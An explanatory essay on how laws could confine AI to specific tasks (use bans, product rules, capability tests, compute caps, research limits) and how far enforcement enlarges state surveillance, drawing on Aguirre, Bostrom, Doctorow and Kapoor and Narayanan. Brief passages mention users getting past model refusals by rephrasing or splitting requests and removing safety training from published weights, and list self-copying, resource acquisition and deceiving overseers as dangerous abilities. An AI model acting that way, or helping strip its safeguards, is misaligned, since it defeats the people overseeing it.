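# Limiting AI to Specific Tasks by Law Without Expanding State Surveillance and Power

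## What it means to limit AI to specific tasks, and what a law can restrict

Limiting AI to specific tasks means setting legal limits on which jobs people may give it, which systems companies may sell, and how powerful a system anyone may build. Lawmakers already do some of this. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Some state laws forbid a single use, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots. Some researchers want to go much further and have governments stop everyone from building a general AI that outperforms humans. To enforce any of these rules, someone has to find out who is breaking them and be able to make them stop. A government that gains the means to do this might later use them for other things. People disagree about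 whether a country can have the limits without the extra powers, and the answer depends a good deal on what the law restricts.

It also depends on the kind of system. A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as predicting the structure of proteins. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives image recognition and chess as examples. It also says that such a system needs retraining before it can take on a new task, which is the property that matters most to a lawmaker. Training means adjusting the numbers inside the system, its "weights", until it does the task well. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, can do many tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for.

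A law on a narrow product limits its task almost automatically. A program approved to read chest X-rays cannot screen loan applications unless its owner collects new data and trains what amounts to a new product, and the regulator could demand a new approval for that. A general-purpose model can switch tasks without any change by its owner, because a user only has to type a different instruction. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the capacity that generates phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) also drafts honest marketing copy. Inspecting the model would not reveal the offence, because the offence lies in what a person asked it to do.

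But a narrow system's purpose can change while its task stays the same. A hospital can treat patients using a model that detects depression from a recorded voice, and an insurer can use the same model to turn applicants away, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) warn in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*.

### Treaties, verification and three kinds of power

A treaty binds the governments that agree to it, and each government then usually has to pass a domestic law, which its police and courts apply to the people and companies on its territory. *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI* suggests that countries can manage most AI by themselves and need international agreement mainly for systems that nobody anywhere may build, since a developer can generally get around a local ban by moving.

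Either sort of law needs verification, meaning checks that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping a rule. Surveillance is the continuing collection of information about people or their activities, by someone with power over them, beyond what shows whether a rule was kept. For example, a cloud company that rents out computers to AI developers already meters their usage to bill them. It could send a regulator each customer's total to check against a legal maximum, which would be verification. The same reporting channel could also carry a running record of who ran which program on what data, and collecting that would be surveillance.

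The term "state power" also covers three different things: what the state knows, what it may force people to do, and how freely it may decide when to act. A law can expand one of these without expanding the others. The risks that Curl and Rozenshtein see in regulating AI through cloud companies include one of each kind. Detailed tracking of customers' work could reveal trade secrets to the state. A power to cut a developer off from its computers would let the state coerce it quickly, much as freezing a bank account does. Officials with broad authority over when to use that power might target companies that the governing party dislikes. A statute that required reports on customers' work but left every penalty to a court would increase what the state knows but hardly increase officials' freedom to decide when to act.

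### Five possible targets

A lawmaker who wants to confine AI can restrict its use, the deployed product, the model's capabilities, the chips and computation behind it, or the research. Curl and Rozenshtein divide a similar range into seven stages, from chip designers to end users. The headcounts below are order-of-magnitude figures. Those for chips and leading developers are based on figures in their guide, and the others are rough estimates.

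| What the law restricts | What the enforcer must find out | About whom | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | What someone did with the system, and in what setting | Users | Millions of people, or thousands of bodies if the ban binds only, say, police forces |
| Deployed product | What the product is for, how often it errs, what harm it has done | Companies that sell or run AI applications | Thousands of firms |
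| Capabilities | What the model can do under test | Model developers | About a dozen at the frontier, with no upper limit once a developer publishes the weights |
| Chips and training compute | Where the chips are, how many work together, how many operations they perform | Chip makers, cloud companies, owners of large data centres | A handful to a few dozen firms |
| Research | What people are studying, writing and sharing | Researchers | Tens of thousands of people at least |

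A use ban forbids using any AI system for a named purpose. It is the most precise of the five. A city that forbids its police to use facial recognition, as several US cities have done, does not restrict its use in people's photo apps. But applying a use ban requires information about context, which someone has to supply. Curl and Rozenshtein note that whether an AI-made picture of a politician is disinformation or satire depends on how people distribute and receive it. A law can require organisations to log prompts, outputs and the reasons for decisions so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened, but the guide lists reduced privacy among the drawbacks of such logs.

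How a ban can be enforced depends heavily on whom it covers. A ban on police use applies to a limited number of institutions that keep records and answer to someone. A ban on anyone using a chatbot for a certain purpose applies to private conversations, and there is no obvious way to enforce it thoroughly without reading some of them. Filtering the general public's activity would also produce many errors. Large online platforms process billions of transactions, and a filter that errs once in a thousand times makes a million mistakes per billion.

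Rules on deployed products intrude less on individuals because the enforcer examines a firm's results, such as the error rate of a diagnostic tool or the bias of hiring software. US agencies for medical devices, road safety and employment discrimination already do this in their own fields, so extending it to AI adds little new state power. However, a health chatbot that also answers insurance questions may fall under two agencies or neither. A product rule can also unintentionally become a rule about users. Texas, for example, requires parental consent before minors open accounts on certain online services, and a service can hardly comply without finding out which users are minors.

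A capability limit forbids building or releasing systems that can do certain things, however they are used. Curl and Rozenshtein cite an estimate of roughly twelve frontier laboratories, which is few enough to inspect. But the inspection is intrusive, because someone outside the company has to test the model, preferably before release. The tests are also not very good yet. They can miss failures nobody thought of, and developers can tune a model to pass them. Testers also can't tell from a model's abilities how it will be used, since one that discusses virology in detail may help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude from such cases that safety is not a property of a model. That seems too strong as a rule for lawmakers. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in every context, and a limit on the model makes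 sense for those.

The figure of twelve also holds only while the developers keep their models' weights private. Once one of them publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can use its capabilities, and users can generally remove its safety measures, as *Keep the Future Human* observes in its chapter *Engineering the future*.

Even fewer companies operate further back in the supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use. Chips also suit enforcement because two developers cannot use the same chip's full capacity at once, so a government can keep someone from having it. Regulators can count the operations a chip performs, and the largest training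 runs need thousands of chips in power-hungry data centres, some of which are visible from satellites. None of this requires knowing what users type. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' existence, location and total capacity.

Export controls on chips can't distinguish between uses. The same chips can run climate models or help design weapons, so the controls hold back both equally. Chip rules also become less effective over time, because they give everyone a reason to find ways to use fewer chips. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, the efficiency of the models from the Chinese company DeepSeek may be an unintended result of American export controls.

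If a better algorithm lets a small cluster do what used to take a large one, a limit on clusters stops working unless the law also restricts research into such algorithms. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, would therefore restrict some research. But because an idea needs no factory and can be sent by email, the enforcer would have to know what people in universities, in companies and at home are working on. American courts might also strike down such restrictions. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the case as an argument against limits on data, and it seems to weigh at least as heavily against limits on publishing research.

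Across the first four targets, moving a rule from users back toward chips generally means that the enforcer deals with fewer people and learns less about what each one does, but the rule blocks more harmless work. Research is an exception, because a rule there would cover many people and also stop much harmless work. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a finding from criminology that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment, and they infer that money spent on detection may do more good than higher fines. This is sensible advice for a rule on twelve laboratories, but applying it to a use ban on the general public would mean watching more people.

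### Aguirre's plan: tools yes, AGI no

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He wants governments to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI). Because people use that term in different ways, he defines it as the combination of high autonomy (the system acts independently), high generality (it can handle many kinds of task) and high intelligence (it is very competent at them). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans.

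Everything else stays legal, with varying degrees of supervision. *Keep the Future Human* gives examples of the least worrying systems, which have only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is only autonomous, a small language model is only general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but narrow. A system with two of the properties, such as a highly capable "oracle" that answers questions on any subject but takes no action, needs careful management but is still a tool. The plan is therefore much looser than a limit to specific tasks, because it permits general systems if they are weak or passive.

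The hard numbers in the plan are about computation, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In *Keep the Future Human* a developer must report the total used in training and operating any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Nobody may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation, though governments could adjust these caps later. Between the duty to report and the prohibition there is thus a factor of 100 on both scales. (For a sense of proportion: a system running at the maximum speed would need 10⁷ seconds, just under four months, to perform as many operations as the total cap allows.)

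Aguirre argues that a worldwide limit on computing would not require "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance". Only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, he says, and oversight could rely on telemetry (automatic readings of how much work the chips are doing) without direct access to data or models. The monitoring software could be open to inspection so that outsiders could confirm that it records nothing else.

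This is plausible for the caps, at least at the start, but much less so for the rest of the plan. A cap on operations doesn't measure autonomy or generality. *Keep the Future Human* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the cap is quite low. The plan therefore has to use heavier liability for developers and licences to draw the line between a tool and an AGI. A regulator, "probably a new agency", would grant the licences on the basis of audits and of documents in which the developer argues that the system is safe. An official who must judge whether an assistant is largely incapable of independent action needs to see far more than telemetry, and has a lot of room for judgement. The licences therefore add more to the state's discretion than the caps add to its knowledge, which grows only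 modestly.

The hardware could also add to coercion. One of the chip functions Aguirre lists is a meter that permits a fixed amount of computation, after which the user needs new permission from whoever governs the chip. Whoever governs the chip could stop the model by withholding that permission. Few firms would be subject to this, but a great many people might depend on the models those firms run.

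Aguirre acknowledges that as hardware gets faster, fixed caps will cover smaller and smaller clusters and perhaps single processors, and that better algorithms may force governments to lower the caps. His answer about surveillance depends on the caps applying to only a handful of companies, and both changes would extend them to many more owners.

### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, start from a system's purpose and extend purpose limitation, a principle already in European data protection law. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides this principle into two parts, both in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Whoever collects personal data must specify an explicit and legitimate purpose at the outset, and must not later process the data in a way incompatible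 with that purpose. Processing for a new purpose can still be allowed if the person consents to it or if it is for scientific research.

The principle covers only personal data, which leaves a gap. In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, psychiatric patients at a university hospital volunteer their medical records and voice recordings. The researchers train a model that predicts depression or anxiety disorders from speech, and they anonymise everything, so that neither the data set nor the model's weights count as personal data any more. They may then sell the model to an insurance company, which records applicants on its telephone hotline and runs the recordings through the model. The GDPR applies to this last step, but an applicant who refuses consent will probably not get a policy. Alternatively, the hospital could give the insurer the anonymised data set to train its own model.

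They propose a definition for each route. For models, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. For data sets, nobody could train a model without proving why the data was originally collected and keeping to that purpose, even if the data is anonymous. Everyone who trains or reuses a model would have to trace the data's purpose and assess what others might do with the model. If the assessment turned up a high-risk use, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database. If the developer also wanted to publish the weights, the authority would decide whether to allow it. It could instead order "hosted access", in which the model stays on the developer's machines and outsiders send it queries.

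The first tier binds an enormous number of people, but the state learns only about those who register. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier welcome what would be the first comprehensive overview of models. It would give the state new knowledge, though more about models than about people. Hosted access shifts some of the monitoring to the developer, who becomes responsible for admitting only users whose purposes fit.

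The proposed rule might not catch the insurer. The paper acknowledges that the company could build the model into a larger risk calculation in which the psychiatric prediction is neither stored nor shown. A register would not reveal this use, so an inspector would have to analyse the insurer's software or an insider would have to disclose it. The paper also calls the GDPR's purpose limitation principle "rather toothless", partly because companies judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. But the first tier of its own proposal also begins with a self-assessment, and a developer who finds no high-risk use has nothing to register.

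General-purpose models are also an awkward fit because developers train them on text that countless people wrote for countless purposes. Read strictly, the first definition would outlaw nearly all such models, but it would restrict almost nothing if "answering questions" counts as a purpose. The idea is most convincing for narrow models with a known data source, like the one in the hospital example. The gap seems to remain under the final text of the EU's AI Act, which came after the preprint. In a talk at Oxford in June 2025, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*) still said that neither the GDPR nor the Act covers the reuse of trained models.

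### Why a ban needs something to measure

A law meant to prevent harm has to restrict something that an inspector can measure before the harm occurs. A ban on "any AI that could lead to human extinction", as campaigners sometimes phrase it, is clear as a slogan but doesn't meet this requirement. The only proof that a system fell under the ban would be the extinction itself, when it would be too late to enforce the law. Because nobody agrees beforehand on which systems could cause extinction, developers would argue that theirs couldn't, and prosecutors would have no definite standard to hold them to.

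Many laws apply even when no harm has occurred. Under the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company for inadequate data security even if no one has stolen any data. Export law punishes supplying restricted software without a license, whether or not the buyer does any damage with it. Nuclear inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from roughly 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so they use those amounts as thresholds.

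Courts regularly apply vague legal terms, such as those separating murder from manslaughter. When a court gets that distinction wrong, the result is a tragedy for the people involved, but society survives and can improve the rule. A ban on AI that might end civilisation has to work the first time. It would also apply to companies with excellent lawyers. Multinationals already arrange their taxes right up to the line between avoidance and evasion, and where the only penalty is a fine, a company can treat it as a cost of doing business. Leaving the line vague on purpose may well deter companies better, because they would be afraid to go near it, but it would also expand the state's discretionary power by letting officials decide case by case where the line is.

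Measurable precursors can also be poor proxies for the harm a law is meant to prevent. The 1994 US assault weapons ban covered specific models, features and magazines of more than ten rounds, and manufacturers removed the features and kept selling much the same rifles. Compute partly shares this problem because it is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier find the AI Act's use of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in place of a judgement about "systemic risk" implausible, since most models on the market in early 2024 were below it and could still do serious harm.

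Tests for specific abilities would probably track the danger better than the FLOP count does. A law could forbid systems that can copy themselves to other machines without help, acquire money and computing power on a large scale, or systematically deceive the people in charge of them. But the enforcer would have to see and decide much more than under a FLOP limit, because it would need access to unreleased models, staff able to run the tests, and the authority to settle disputes about the results.

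## The argument that enforcing such limits enlarges the state

Some critics of AI limits think that enforcing them always leaves the state larger, whether the law counts operations, tests models or bans uses. Nobody seems to have set the argument out step by step, but its parts appear in a 2011 talk by the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow and in more recent essays on AI policy. Put together, it has five premises:

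1. Nobody can build a general-purpose machine that runs every program except the forbidden ones.
2. Enforcers therefore have to watch what people run or lock people's machines.
3. Watching or locking on the scale required gives the state new power.
4. Governments extend such powers once they have them.
5. As AI gets cheaper to build, the watching has to reach smaller and smaller actors.

If all five claims are true, a state must keep growing to maintain a limit on AI. But some are weaker than others, and some hold only for certain kinds of AI.

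### Why no computer leaves out just one program

*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) is about copyright, though Doctorow expects the same fight over everything from self-driving cars to gene sequencing. He begins with a rule of thumb that serves lawmakers well for most technology, which is that a specialized machine can lose a feature and still work, but a simple, general tool can't be made to exclude one use. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, and the car is still a car. Bank robbers also need wheels to get away, but nobody asks for a wheel that works for everyone except robbers, because people understand that a wheel is too simple and general for that. Doctorow argues that a computer is much more like the wheel, though lawmakers who think of software as a feature will assume that a computer without a certain program is like a car without a phone.

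A general-purpose computer can carry out any sequence of a small set of basic instructions. Forbidden programs use the same instructions as permitted ones, so a manufacturer cannot block them by removing part of the computer. It can instead add another program that checks on the rest. A games console that plays only approved games is therefore a complete computer with extra software that stops the owner from installing other programs or shutting down unwanted ones. Doctorow calls this a computer with spyware.

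He has partial support from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no checking program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether that program's results have a given property. But a checker can still be usually right, or it can block every program that isn't on an approved list, as game consoles do.

For AI, the premise has to cover both the chip and the model. Doctorow is right about chips, since nothing in a chip distinguishes the arithmetic of a protein model from that of a chatbot. But he was thinking of tasks that every computer can do quickly, such as copying a song. A laptop that performs 10¹³ operations per second would need around 30,000 years to run the training program for a 10²⁵ FLOP model, so a law against training such a model doesn't have to keep the program off anybody's laptop.

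Unlike a chip, a model can to some extent be built to exclude particular uses. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they can try to remove dangerous knowledge with the "forgetting" techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor mention in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. A refusal by itself gives nobody information about the user. But refusals are unreliable, because people can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply. So the premise is true of chips and of published models, but only roughly true of a model that stays on its developer's computers.

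### Watching, locking and the alternatives

Doctorow describes how each restriction on copying leads to another. A company that wants to sell a film for 24 hours encrypts the file and supplies a program that unlocks it under certain conditions. It then has to stop customers from saving the unlocked film or finding the key inside the program. Some will manage anyway, so it also has to stop them from sharing the film, the key and the method. In 1996 governments agreed on a copyright treaty that led to laws against most of these acts by customers, but copying kept getting easier. Sony sold six million audio CDs containing software that watched for attempts to read the sound files, blocked them, and concealed its own presence. Doctorow concludes that all attempts to control personal computers end in software like this, and that all attempts to control the internet end in surveillance and censorship.

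That is a fair description of the copyright wars, but in that case nearly everyone owned the necessary equipment and a single leak was enough. Where an activity depends on something scarce, a government can control the supply instead. A chip export rule binds a few sellers and doesn't require monitoring or locking domestic users' machines, although it does nothing about chips that buyers already have. A state can also wait until someone suffers harm and then make the responsible company pay.

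Many people also use AI through hosted chatbots, which run on the provider's servers. The provider can refuse to answer a question, so the state need only deal with the provider. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested a similar arrangement for biology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A country could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that synthesises it.

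Limits are easier to enforce when a company hosts the model, but someone still has to monitor users. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a developer responsible for stopping misuse has a reason to collect more information about users, for example by giving a chatbot access to their search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. How much the state gains then depends on when it may demand the company's records. Hosting doesn't help with published weights, which users run on their own hardware. A government that really wants to prevent a particular use of those weights seems to face the choice Doctorow described between watching and locking.

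### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper also gives the most extreme answer to how much surveillance enforcement could require. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and balls in various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

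Bostrom's main example is a world in which physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The government could ban nuclear physics, but students would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. After the first few cities were destroyed, Bostrom expects there would be informants, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring, and he calls this the optimistic scenario.

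The hypothesis itself is a conditional. If technology continues to develop, it will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

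- **Limited preventive policing.** States lack the real-time surveillance and interception that would make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, especially something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
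- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, he sees four possible ways out: restrict technology, change people's motives, or build either the policing or the global governance that the world now lacks. He considers it unrealistic to stop technology altogether, and changing motives fails if one remaining fanatic is enough to cause disaster, so policing and global governance are the options left.

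To show what sufficient policing might look like, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs check on the officers.

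Bostrom does not estimate what this would cost. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. (For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 that makes about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 percent if one adjusts GDP for price levels in different countries and a little over 1 percent at market exchange rates.)

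He doesn't recommend building it. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately, and he explicitly declines to judge whether the reasons for such surveillance outweigh the reasons against it, most of which he omits because they are well known. He claims that the possibility of a black ball gives people one additional reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason is strong in proportion to the probability of the hypothesis. In practice, he suggests starting with partial measures in the most dangerous fields, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff. He does consider building the full system in advance and leaving it on standby, because a crisis might allow only hours or days to react.

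Bostrom's paper discusses AI mostly in connection with powerful actors, so its freedom tag is not a forecast of what limiting AI would involve. He lists AI among the technologies that might tempt states to strike first, and in a note he describes developers who race toward superintelligence and launch a system before it is safe because a rival might do so. Such actors are few, and he finds it unclear how domestic surveillance would help with them. He thinks it could even make conflicts between states worse. His case for watching everybody applies to AI only if a lone person with commonly available equipment could use it to cause a catastrophe.

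The scale of enforcement required also depends on how much damage one violation does. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people, and a system that stops 99.9 percent of them still misses eight. If each of the eight can destroy a city, civilisation survives, though with terrible losses. If any of them can release a germ that kills billions, the system has failed. Most violations of an AI law would do far less damage than either. Bostrom says of polluters in a severe climate crisis that it is tolerable if some "slip through the cracks", since emissions take time to build up and the state can hold people accountable afterwards. Some violations would be tolerable for the same reasons under a ban on, say, AI that screens job applicants by their facial expressions.

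### How much power the state gains

In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to tell ordinary rules from worrying ones. The essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is an abnormal technology with risks that even its developers cannot foresee, and that governments may therefore have to keep some products off the market.

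For Kapoor and Narayanan, three features make an intervention extraordinary. First, it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated, especially if a less restrictive remedy exists. Second, it limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts the maker of a tool because criminals might misuse it. Third, it bypasses the normal processes of government through emergency declarations or executive orders. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

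By this standard they call US export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they rank a rumoured order on voluntary pre-release testing fairly low. A licence for every new model would rank much higher, particularly if a president imposed it alone. The marks help in judging how much justification a power needs, but they are less useful for judging how big the power is. An elected legislature could respond to well-documented harm by letting the police read everyone's chatbot conversations. This would carry only one of the three marks, the restriction of innocent people, yet the state would learn more from it than from any rule on data centres.

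At present a limit on the largest training runs would give the state power over very few people. According to *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated data page from the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips used as a common unit of measurement. The biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes. Officials can find sites that large without monitoring anyone's private life. They do gain leverage over the owners, which can be considerable but is not automatic. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the US Constitution significantly constrains both the licensing of models and the classification of AI research.

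A law that forbids the police to use AI for mass surveillance makes the state weaker than it would otherwise be. Narayanan and Kapoor count mass surveillance, concentration of power and support for authoritarian governments among the risks of AI itself. Bostrom's panopticon shows how AI makes such surveillance possible. A government could always hand out cameras, but it could never have hired enough officers to watch all the recordings, and AI can watch them instead.

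This defence works much better for bans on government uses than for limits on who may build powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations concentrates power further, and that making it widely available is often the better protection against abuse. They concede that such openness could be disastrous if superintelligent AI proved possible and hard to control, and they call the tension "inescapable". The tension would be worst under a law that stopped private companies from building the strongest systems but exempted the government, because the state would then have the power to enforce the rule and be the only one with the technology.

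### Whether the powers keep growing

Governments can extend a power by using it for a new purpose, which is called function creep, or by demanding more of it for the original purpose because the first version didn't work. The arguments for these two kinds of extension are different.

Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning about function creep from the writer Julian Sanchez. Sanchez imagines a camera in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law scrupulously for years, the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took office, and by then they would be difficult to remove. Bostrom accepts that a standby system carries a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before it operates, and that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from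 being built in a panic. Both are possible, but he leaves open how likely the safeguards are to work.

Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned mainly with the second kind of growth. They argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly, they say, but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb requires enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck in their view, since the basic techniques are public and the best freely available models are only months behind the leading ones. A government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to hosted ones, which would require a licensing system. Before long it might be deciding which research people may publish. They think this has already begun,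 citing the US government's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as one example. The next powerful digital technology would then prompt the same demands.

Doctorow makes the same point with the nursery rhyme about the old lady who swallows a spider to catch a fly and then a bird to catch the spider. When a rule can't achieve its aim, its supporters tend to conclude that it didn't go far enough.

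Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes such restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each release, or control the movement of researchers between countries. The question seems reasonable. Aguirre's plan gives only a partial answer, because it sets exact caps on computation but lets governments lower them later.

They probably underestimate the bottleneck in advanced chips, however. These chips differ from uranium, but a handful of firms make nearly all of them, and they can't be downloaded. Nor do all of their own historical examples show escalation. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions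 back. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but Congress eventually passed something much narrower. But they also mention that terrorism with dynamite helped the FBI expand its surveillance.

A government may also give up when a restriction becomes hard to enforce, as happened with encryption, when the restrictions were failing and honest businesses needed the software. Bostrom expects enforcement to escalate instead where people have seen the danger firsthand. He thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If he is right, escalation is most likely for the AI systems that people fear most, which are also the ones with the best case for a limit.

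### How fast a limit on chips has to shrink

The premise about smaller actors is the only one of the five that anyone can work out in numbers. Suppose a law lets anyone own up to 16 H100 chips without supervision, because the legislature believes that 16 are just too few to train a dangerous model. Researchers then find ways to train the same model with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of chips that is just too few after *t* years is 16/*r*ᵗ, and it reaches one chip when

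*t* = log 16 / log *r*.

This gives about 2.5 years for a threefold yearly fall and about 1.5 years for a sixfold one. Since 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, one can also count four halvings.

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the halving time at about eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, or nearly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). *The Price of Progress* studied the cost of running models, so its agreement with estimates for training may be partly luck.

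Later estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on AI research, is at the top end. It examines the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute needed halved every two months.

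| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 16 chips become one |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 2.7 years (1.7 to 4.7) |
| Threefold, for illustration | 3-fold | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold, for illustration | 6-fold | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.2 years (0.7 to 4) |
| MIRI, high estimate | about 60-fold | 8 months |

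These times rest on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that small clusters benefit as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study described in the Epoch AI newsletter, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the savings from this and other changes come to more than 20,000-fold, or 2.2-fold for each year of progress. That is roughly the scale of sixteen H100s, which perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year at 40 percent of their maximum speed. At 2.2-fold a year, the limit would fall from sixteen chips to one in about 3.5 years. But the study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it left out gains from better training data.

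Those gains may be the larger part, and some of them depend on stronger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a big one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computation. If a ban did stop companies from building stronger models, developers would have no new ones to distill, though anyone could still use those already published. A ban would presumably also slow research, and all of the estimates come from years when companies spent heavily to speed it up.

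The calculation also assumes that 16 chips are only just too few to train a dangerous model when the law takes effect. A cautious legislature would leave a margin. If the dangerous level today were 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap in Aguirre's plan, a year's work on 16 chips would fall short by a factor of about 5,000. Progress would use up that margin in nearly eight years at threefold a year, 3.7 years at tenfold and about two years at sixtyfold, and the limit would not have to start shrinking until then. To work out how long it has, a legislature therefore needs to know both the rate of progress and how much computation a dangerous model takes, and nobody knows the second with any confidence.

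Better hardware shortens all these times if the law counts chips instead of their computing capacity. Even if the law counts capacity, better hardware lets more people afford what it forbids. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49 percent more AI chip performance each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of training a given model by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

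Large training runs are physically conspicuous and becoming more so, because the computation behind leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading run in two years will be 25 times as large as one today. But if efficiency triples each year, someone else will then be able to match today's leading model with a ninth of the computation. A law that applies only to the most advanced systems can still be enforced at a few enormous buildings, whereas a law that keeps everyone below a fixed level of capability requires enforcers to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Narayanan and Kapoor have the second kind of law in mind when they write that watching data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper and that effective restrictions would take "increasingly draconian measures".

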